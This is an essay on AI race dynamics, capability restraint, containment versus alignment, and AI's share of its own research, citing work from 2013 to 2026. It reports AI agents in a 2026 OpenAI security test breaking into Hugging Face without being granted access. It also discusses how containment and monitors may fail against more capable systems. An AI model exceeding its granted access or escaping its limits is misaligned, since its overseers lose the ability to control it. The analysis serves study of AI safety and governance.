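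### How a race wears away safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety rival teams would give up to be first. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from full safety to none therefore adds one point to a team's score, so the larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

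Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

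(If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.) With μ at 2, the formulas for this case and for two cases in which teams know more give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

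More teams and more enmity raise the danger, as expected. Less obviously, knowledge of capabilities can raise it too. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 points, it builds an AI with a 70 percent chance of disaster, because the runner-up would overtake a more careful leader. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell a close race from an easy one, so they aren't tempted to cut precautions especially far when the race is close.

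Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that safety precautions always slow a team down, and the teams in their model could not make agreements. Once teams can agree to slow down, secrecy looks much less attractive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In that model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back. The two results are compatible, because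 knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners, while a team that has promised to wait needs to know whether its rival is waiting too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a simplified race game, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. The second result suggests that a race may be easier to prevent than to stop, though a laboratory game is weak evidence of how governments would act.

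### The American case for speed

US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he wanted to talk about opportunity before safety. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He argued that a new industrial revolution was possible but would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks (VOA, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and military purposes, and he promised to block such efforts (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he declined to sign the summit's final statement.

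Vance said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a remark Hodges (2025) quoted in an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and declared it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It also recommended investing in research on how AI models work internally and how people can control them. The administration therefore supported putting some resources into control but firmly rejected slowing AI development.

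Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing to build AGI before arguing against it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. A country's security would therefore depend on who gets there first. The argument also assumes that at least one rival is racing or soon will be. If these assumptions hold, a country that holds back only ensures that somebody else builds dangerous AI, perhaps a government that would use it to make its own rule permanent.

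Self-accelerating research makes the case stronger. If one country is three months ahead when AI takes over its research and speeds it up eightfold (the median guess in the Forethought model), it will have made two years of progress at the old rate by the time its rival reaches the same point. That could make a three-month lead, which hardly matters today, decisive.

Some people who favor racing also see it as the way to make restraint possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, then use its military superiority and the promise of shared benefits to bring other countries in. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce safety rules. This is a more serious position than indifference to risk, because a country with a two-year lead can use some of that time to proceed more cautiously. But its rivals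 can reason in the same way, and if they all race to gain a lead, perhaps none of them will have one.

### What racing does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant all these assumptions, including that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. They argue that racing would still be a mistake, partly because it would weaken the safety research that is supposed to make the race survivable.

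If racing makes capability grow twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. They therefore make less safety progress at every level, and less in total by the time any given level arrives. This holds even if alignment research depends on frontier models, because a racing country gets each model earlier but has less time to learn from it before the next one.

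More safety researchers could make up for some of the lost time. If they duplicate one another's work as much as in the earlier example, where doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 52 percent, a country that halves the time needs more than three times as many of them to get the same work done. But competition rewards assigning people and AI systems to capability work instead.

Nora Belrose's view of alignment suggests a possible reply. If engineers learn nearly everything they can from a model in its first few months, they lose little when a two-year period is cut to one. Nobody has measured how quickly research on one generation of models stops producing new findings. The reply is least plausible for problems that appear only after long use or when many systems interact.

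Much safety research also assumes that developers can stop. They test models for dangerous abilities so that they can hold back any that fail. A developer that is unable to wait gains little from learning that its next step is unsafe.

Even complete success at alignment would leave other dangers. AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing it, and competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up very much, and the secrecy of a race makes public debate harder.

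### What the winner would win

Winning the race to advanced AI may bring less power than it seems. A very advanced AI might give its owner overwhelming power over countries that have only today's systems, but much less over a rival one generation behind. A country may need to be many generations ahead to dominate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to gain and keep.

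Rivals can catch up by stealing a leading model, which gives them the benefit of years of spending at once. On a common five-level scale of security, people generally place AI companies at level two or three, well short of what it takes to keep out the best-resourced governments. Competitors can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. Lawfare makes a similar point about published knowledge. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A country that races may therefore help its rivals advance too.

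Rivals could also sabotage data centers or attack them with missiles if they thought they were about to lose everything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the United States could lower this risk by showing convincingly that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

An intelligence explosion might still put one country far ahead before its rivals could respond with theft or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an explosion would also raise the risk that nobody stays in control of the winning systems, and a country that has lost control of its AI has not won the race. That is a good reason not to want such a lead, but it offers little comfort to the country that is behind, which would face either a dominant rival or a dominant AI that nobody controls.

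They express the whole argument as a game between two countries. Each stage changes one payoff:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | One races alone: the racer | One races alone: the other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

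The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that by the third row racing is no longer the dominant choice. Strictly, racing still never does worse there, since it ties with holding back if the rival holds back and does one point better if the rival races. Only the last row gives a country a positive reason to hold back, so the argument depends on the gains from cooperation as well as the dangers of racing.

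In the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. The exact figure means little, since the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. But that order also implies that a country should race if it is sure its rival will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not commit themselves on that last case. They say no one can be sure, and they think a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. They also cite a study that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. This evidence can go out of date quickly, and a government that waits for proof that its rival is racing may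 get it too late.

### Deterrence and agreement

One way a country can make a rival less likely to race is to threaten to sabotage its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a version of this in 2025, calling it *mutually assured AI malfunction* by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each power would expect the others to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, first in secret, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical strikes, so none would try.

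Deterrence could buy time, but it has serious weaknesses. If companies learn to keep saboteurs out, missiles are the only threat left. A government could also bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. And as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually no longer need a single large facility that a rival could attack. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about deterrence.

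Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are much more confident about cooperation. Countries could agree on mandatory safety tests or on not building AGI for now, check one another's compliance and punish violations, for example with economic sanctions. Rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and a race that is dangerous even for the winner gives each side a selfish reason to do so again, but only if its leaders believe in the danger. They do not estimate how likely such an agreement is.

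### Carlsmith on the forms of restraint and their dangers

Carlsmith examines these practical difficulties more closely. He calls deliberately limiting or slowing AI development *capability restraint*, and he doubts that the great powers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

In his example, a country that rushes ahead alone runs a 50 percent risk of extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival rushes ahead instead, the risk is 60 percent and the rival otherwise leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent and neither side dominates. Suppose a country values leading the world at 1 and extinction at 0, and puts the undominated world midway between its own leadership and its rival's. If the rival waits, the country does better by rushing only if it values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, almost as low as extinction. If the rival rushes, the country should try to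 develop advanced AI first.

This is the middle case of Grace's game, in which each side does best to copy the other. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only if they work together. Pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces its rivals will certainly cheat gives them a reason to cheat. Carlsmith adds that leaders who don't believe AI is dangerous are not in this game, since they would rush ahead whatever anyone else did.

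Restraint can take several forms, and each has a different weakness:

- **Spending a lead.** A developer that is ahead slows down on its own, as in Alexander's "surgical pause". It has only as much time as its lead.
- **Dropping out.** A developer stops even though it will fall behind. It can still publish safety research, but the developers who carry on remain as dangerous as before.
- **National regulation.** A government requires every company to show that its next system is safe. This binds domestic competitors equally, but it does not bind foreign ones.
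- **International agreement.** Several countries slow down together. This would do the most, and it is the hardest to arrange.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulation. An aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and companies can show it confidential designs without their competitors seeing them. Hostile countries have no equally neutral inspector. If the United States had to justify its next system to an international body, it would fear that secrets in its submission would reach China. An agreement that only imposed bans would avoid this problem, but it would never allow anyone to go ahead once a system was safe.

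Better algorithms also weaken any limit on chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic research, which depends on experiments that need compute, but automation might speed it up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could have afforded to train a frontier model, but falling costs would allow more of them to do so. Carlsmith concludes that limits on compute could probably hold for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

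He worries most about concentrated power. Because no neutral inspector exists, the easiest way to enforce restraint worldwide may be to merge all advanced AI development into one project, or to let one country grow strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever ran that project or country could abuse their power. Preventing secret work on algorithms would also require surveillance far more intrusive than counting chips.

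Restraint could also lose democracies their lead, either because they regulate themselves more strictly than their rivals or because a freeze gives the rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith criticizes safety advocates who refuse to admit this. But unrestrained AI also concentrates power in whichever company or government gets ahead, and a slower pace would leave more time to build legal checks on it. The danger is therefore mainly an argument against particular designs for restraint, above all a single global project. He favors preparing to slow down when the evidence justifies it.

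### AI as an ordinary technology

People who think AI will stay controllable see no need for these measures. The most developed case for that view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge.

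Their first premise is that AI spreads slowly. Inventing a method, building a useful product with it and reorganizing work around that product are separate steps, and the later ones depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and methods of work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

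They also distinguish capability from *power*, the ability to change the world. A highly capable system with no access to money, machines or networks has little power, and people decide how much access it gets. They think many arguments about superintelligence move too quickly from capability to power. They expect much human work to shift to supervising AI, using methods engineers already know, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the permissions it needs. These methods are largely containment, and they do not require solving alignment first. A company would also not put an AI system in charge of something vital until it had worked well on less important tasks.

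Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience* to *non-proliferation*. Non-proliferation means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, through licenses or limits on publishing models. They think it is hard to enforce as costs fall, and that it leaves society fragile because one leak or one bad decision by those in control could defeat the whole approach. Resilience means helping society withstand harm from whatever AI exists, for example by fixing software faster, screening orders for dangerous DNA and reporting accidents. Buterin's defensive technologies serve the same purpose. Resilience also addresses Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power, since many separate defenses need no central authority.

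The two later narrowed the gap with their opponents somewhat. In September 2025 they explained that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. Two months later, they published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that alignment remained unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely such AI is to arrive that soon, and how quickly it would change the world.

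The agent incidents of 2026 make the distinction between capability and power harder to maintain. In July, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had decided to give them that access. They gained it through their own skill, so capability can turn into power without anyone's permission, at least in computing. Slow diffusion through the economy offered no protection, because the agents were still in a laboratory, where a software intelligence explosion would also happen.

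Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the break-in was a failure of ordinary security and did not lead to a lasting loss of control. The Singapore contributors think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which supports the claim that familiar tools work. But it also weakens the hope that companies will reliably use those tools, since the laboratories know more about these risks than almost anyone else. The incidents are a stronger reason to put containment first than to give up on it.

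### LeCun's doubt about current methods

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In his view, they lack a reliable model of the physical world and cannot really plan.

One of his arguments compares the data children and AI models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train the largest models. Yet the child understands how objects move and fall, and no amount of reading seems to teach this as well. The comparison is rough, since much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, but it helps explain why AI that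 can pass professional exams doesn't yet clear a dinner table as well as a child.

LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If each step of an answer has a 0.1 percent chance of going irretrievably wrong, a model gets through 1,000 steps about 37 percent of the time and through 10,000 steps almost never. This argument would be decisive if models could not notice their mistakes, but an agent can recover from many of them by running its own program and trying again when it fails. Agents have completed steadily longer programming tasks since LeCun first made the argument. His case is stronger for robots and the physical world than for software, which makes up most of AI research.

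LeCun does expect machines to match people eventually, but by other methods. He favors systems that predict the consequences of their actions and choose actions that meet fixed objectives, with built-in guardrails they cannot ignore. Someone would still have to write the objectives and guardrails correctly, which is the difficulty Wiener saw with the war-game machine.

If LeCun is right, people have more time than the forecasters of an intelligence explosion believe, but some of today's safety research may be aimed at the wrong kind of system. For instance, methods that depend on reading a language model's written reasoning might be useless on a machine that plans without words. Systems below the human level could also still do harm, since an AI agent does not have to understand the physical world to break into a company's computers.

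Doubts like LeCun's or Narayanan and Kapoor's weigh most heavily against a long pause that begins now, because it would hold back development just as much even if the danger never came. They weigh much less against an if-then commitment, which requires a developer to stop only if a model reaches a set threshold. If current methods stall before then, the developer never has to stop and will have spent little more than the cost of the tests.

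## The claim that containment must come before alignment, to early 2026

A developer that promises to stop at a threshold must also be able to stop the system it has already built. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks the industry has neglected this. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X in January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). He meant that people should be able to restrict AI systems (containment) before relying on giving them good aims (alignment). Most advocates of control compare it with capability, whereas Suleyman compares these two parts of control and puts containment first.

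### A book about technologies that spread

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and synthetic biology, in September 2023, while others were debating a pause. The book defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and possibly even close down technologies. This includes laws, inspections and treaties, so it is much broader than a limit on a single program. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he gave aviation as an example of success, where "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made aircraft very safe.

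Licensing made aircraft safe but did not stop them from spreading. Suleyman thinks very little can stop the spread of a useful technology, because people always want new tools, nobody can uninvent a tool once it exists, and users find purposes for it that its makers never intended. Katja Grace's examples of technologies that people held back do not really contradict him. A ban that eventually ends, like the one on strep A vaccine trials, succeeds if the goal is a delay but not if the limit has to last.

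He expected AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain than earlier inventions because a few people can do enormous harm with them, they improve very fast, they have uses in almost every field, and they can increasingly act without a person directing them.

Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them. But they are very expensive and difficult to build, their danger is obvious, and governments have worked hard to limit them. The world has also been lucky several times. AI lacks most of these advantages. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. AI resembles the bomb only at the frontier, where Suleyman estimated that competing will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next decade, in a podcast quoted in Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman,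 the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. It may therefore be feasible to limit who builds the most capable model of the day, but much harder to stop others from matching it five years later.

Suleyman concluded that containment is probably impossible, but also that it must be possible if humanity is to flourish. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, and needing containment is no evidence that it is possible. A more charitable reading is that the odds are poor but not zero, and that people can improve them. His steps are then worth taking even if together they will probably fail, as long as their drawbacks are smaller than the danger they remove.

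The book ends with ten such steps:

| Where they apply | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and companies | Technical safety, audits, responsible makers, better business incentives | A minimum share of research budgets for safety, a reliable off switch, testing by outsiders |
| Governments | Choke points, government action, alliances | Limits on advanced chips, licenses for developers, a tax on automation, a treaty with an international audit body |
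| Society | Culture, popular movements | Sharing failures openly, public pressure on companies and politicians |
| Everywhere | Coherence | Making the other nine reinforce one another |

The list contains all three versions of "control before capability". The minimum budget share concerns allocation, and a license that depends on passing tests concerns sequence. Choke points concern pacing, since Suleyman wanted to use them to slow development and gain time for regulators and defensive technologies. He told Axios that he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than regulate too late.

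In the same interview, he said he expected human control to remain possible because AI runs on physical chips and cables. In a survey of 213 experts for Axios, only 19 percent were confident that people would stay in control of AI.

### Humanist superintelligence

Two years later, Suleyman was also less confident. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft and explained its purpose in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to keep a superintelligence safe. He now treated containment and alignment as separate tasks. In his view, a superintelligence that kept improving itself would need both constantly and forever, and every company and government that had one would have to succeed at both.

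Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run a superintelligence for ten years, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep control for the whole decade is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent instead, the chance of this rises to about 90 percent. So people must either make failures extremely rare or build fewer systems that could fail so badly.

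Suleyman advocated *humanist superintelligence*, his name for very advanced AI that concentrates on particular fields, has real restrictions on its autonomy and remains subordinate to people. He wanted both a focus on human interests and faster innovation, "but in that order". In a shorter statement of this view, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that an unbounded entity with total autonomy must be avoided "at all costs". In a podcast quoted by NDTV Profit, he called a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of people "the anti-goal".

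His best example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85 percent of the difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges for its readers, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at most. Chess programs show that a narrow system can be superhuman and cause little worry. Money, weapons and other people's computers would be little help to a system that can only diagnose illness, so it would plausibly be easier to contain than a general one.

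The idea is weaker in at least two places. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other AI models. If those models are general-purpose, building a narrow product on top of them does not make them narrower. The first use on Suleyman's own list, an AI companion that would help people learn, work, organize their lives and get things done, also covers more than one field.

The third is that some fields are dangerous in themselves. A system that did only AI research would be highly specialized, yet it could set off a software intelligence explosion. One that specialized in breaking into computers could do harm without knowing any medicine. The danger therefore depends on which field a system works in and what it can reach, and the number of fields it covers is a poor guide to either.

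Suleyman admitted that there was a collective action problem, because less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He called for coordination among companies and governments but did not propose a mechanism in the essay.

### The January post and Microsoft's interests

In a post on 7 January 2026, Microsoft's AI chief argued that containment must come before alignment. By NDTV Profit's account, containment means the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce those constraints. Without it, he said, alignment was little better than "asking nicely". The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is* reports that he objected to treating the two as interchangeable because they are different technical problems.

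The meaning of containment had narrowed since 2023, from society's control over a whole technology in the book to a developer's control over a system in the post. A developer can succeed at this while society fails to contain the technology, for instance if one laboratory keeps its own model securely confined while a dozen others copy the methods and leave their models unconfined.

Suleyman's employer also has a stake in this. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and limited the size of the models it could train. The companies revised that agreement in October 2025, a few days before the essay. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the new team as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race, although Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to AGI. A company that is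 behind loses less than its rivals if everyone accepts limits on general-purpose systems. Microsoft can also profit from such systems without building them, because it owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic.

This is a reason to judge Microsoft by what it does. It is weak evidence that Suleyman is insincere, since he was arguing for containment in 2023, when he ran a different AI company. His motives also don't affect whether the order he proposes is right.

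### What Microsoft has done since

In February 2026 the company issued an updated *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how it tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. On 14 September it opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a 37-page draft for its own "MAI" models. The company plans to publish a revised version by the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027. It had not trained any of its existing models on the draft.

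The draft's "Human Control Requirements", as summarized in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), require a model to accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. The model must stay within its authorized task, and must not set itself new goals, gain extra access or hide its actions from auditors. It should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Microsoft accepts a narrower system in exchange for keeping control, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. One test scenario, described in InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), checks whether a model told to halt a file transfer does so without deciding by itself to undo what it has already done.

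These rules are sensible, but most of them are alignment rather than containment. A model trained to allow itself to be switched off will do so only if the training worked, and teaching a model to stay within a boundary is different from building a boundary it cannot cross. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise counted teaching a machine to stay within constraints among the methods that shape its goals. The draft also includes measures that do not depend on the model's goals, such as outside checks and thresholds based on training compute, which TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* mentions. Still, the company that most wants containment to come first has so far written mainly about how its models should behave.

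Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Two days after the draft appeared, he published an essay attacking the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, because it leaves open whether Claude might be conscious. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, summarized Suleyman's fear that an AI which believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control. TecnoAndroid reports that he called this a hypothesis to test. If containment worked reliably whatever a system wanted, its beliefs about its rights would matter much less, so Suleyman evidently thinks that limits hold better when the system does not resent them.

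### A proof that containment is impossible

A much older mathematical result seems to rule out Suleyman's first step. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence. They relied on the *halting problem*. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

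The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that can examine any program and always tell correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T, which is only a harmless calculation, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise does not.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem for every T, which is impossible, and therefore no such checker can exist.

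For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. A perfect checker would have to settle that question to decide whether a program that begins with this search is dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program and take in data as complex as the state of the world. If so, nobody can write a program that always predicts whether the superintelligence will do harm.

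The proof is valid, but it rules out only a very demanding kind of containment. Under its definition, a system is containable only if people can stop it whenever it would do harm *and* let it act at all other times. An over-cautious checker meets only the first condition, because it approves what it can show to be harmless and blocks everything else. It would refuse to run the program with the prime numbers without ever determining whether refusing was necessary. Such a checker is certainly possible, since one that blocks every program would qualify. The proof establishes that perfect safety requires blocking some harmless and perhaps useful actions. The practical question is how many, and computability theory cannot answer it.

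Developers can also choose to build a kind of program that they know how to check, so they do not need a method that works for every possible program. Programmers already prove that some software, such as programs that schedule trains, has the properties it needs. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it because they thought that a machine restricted enough to check would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

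That is a claim about usefulness, and the proof doesn't support it. Suleyman in effect assumes it is false when he expects specialized systems to deliver nearly all the benefits. But the reply looks weaker in another way, because nobody can yet prove much about what today's large neural networks will do, even in a narrow field.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the practical difficulty with a puzzle about very small programs. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols. For programs with five internal states, the best example known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 others never stop. One six-state program runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. If people cannot predict machines this small, they can hardly expect to predict a superintelligence. In 2024, however, an online collaboration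 settled all the remaining five-state cases and proved that 47,176,870 steps was the longest run. A problem with no general solution may still be solvable in the particular cases people care about.

The argument also doesn't support either side of the dispute over whether containment or alignment should come first. A more general theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues cite, extends the result from harm to almost any feature of what a program does, so whether an arbitrary program is aligned is undecidable too. The second step of the proof also assumes that one kind of containment works, namely that T cannot affect the outside world while it runs.

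The paper's conclusion is more modest. People run billions of programs and are confident for all practical purposes that no phone app will start a nuclear war, though they have no proof. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted only that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

### Which should come first

The slogan about steering is false if taken literally. People often influence others they could not restrain, and an AI system could likewise be well aligned and do no harm while completely unconfined.

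However, its developers would not know this in advance. They learn whether alignment has worked by watching how a system behaves, and they need to survive the cases in which it has not. A chemist puts on goggles before testing a new mixture for the same reason. This is the best argument for Suleyman's view that containment must come before alignment, but it does not imply that containment is more important or deserves more of the money.

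People who put alignment first think containment will eventually fail. One contributor to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that people will keep improving AI until it outsmarts them, whether that takes a day or a hundred years, and that the only thing that matters then is whether its goals are close enough to theirs. Limits stop only what their designers anticipated, and a much more capable system may think of something else. Its owners will also want to loosen the limits, because a confined system earns less.

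If alignment is the only protection, it has to work where evidence is scarcest. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in an interview that Reed (2026) summarized, thought companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. At that stage, limits are also becoming unreliable. Someone who accepts both points should worry less about whether containment or alignment comes first and more about whether to build the next system at all.

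A simple model shows how the two protections combine. Suppose a system does serious harm only if it is misaligned and its limits also fail. The chance of harm is then the chance that it is misaligned multiplied by the chance that the limits fail if it is. The figures are invented:

| System | Limits fail if it is misaligned | Harm, if 20% likely to be misaligned | Harm, if 2% likely to be misaligned |
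|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than people | 2% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| About as capable as people | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Far more capable | 95% | 19% | 1.9% |

In each row, halving either chance halves the danger, so neither protection comes first in principle, and the next dollar should go toward whichever chance it would reduce by the larger proportion. But the rows also suggest a sequence, because containment provides most of the protection while systems are weak and almost none once they are far more capable than people. So it makes sense to rely on containment early and use that time to improve alignment, which must eventually provide nearly all the protection. This agrees with Suleyman that containment should come first, and with his opponents that alignment matters most in the end. It assumes that better alignment methods will arrive before containment stops working, which no one can guarantee.

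Combining protections in this way fits the layered defense that *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* recommends. Several layers help because their weaknesses seldom coincide, but this is less true when the layers share a cause of failure. For example, a company in a hurry may both train its model carelessly and leave its test environment unsecured, which makes the danger greater than an estimate based on an average company.

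Neither protection helps if the danger comes from the people in charge of the system. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, and that much alignment work speeds up progress toward dangerous capabilities. A system confined to its owner's computers and perfectly obedient to him could still design a weapon for him. Preventing that takes licenses, inspections and agreements between countries. Suleyman's 2023 definition of containment includes these measures, but the narrower definition in his January post does not.

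## How much AI now contributes to its own development, 2026

Containment works best on weak systems, so how long people can rely on it depends on how fast systems improve. If AI already speeds up its own development, people have less time than they would expect from past progress. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does, and outsiders checked some of them. The figures range from a quarter of the work to a twelvefold gain in productivity, mostly because they measure different things.

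### Counting code

In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May, its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

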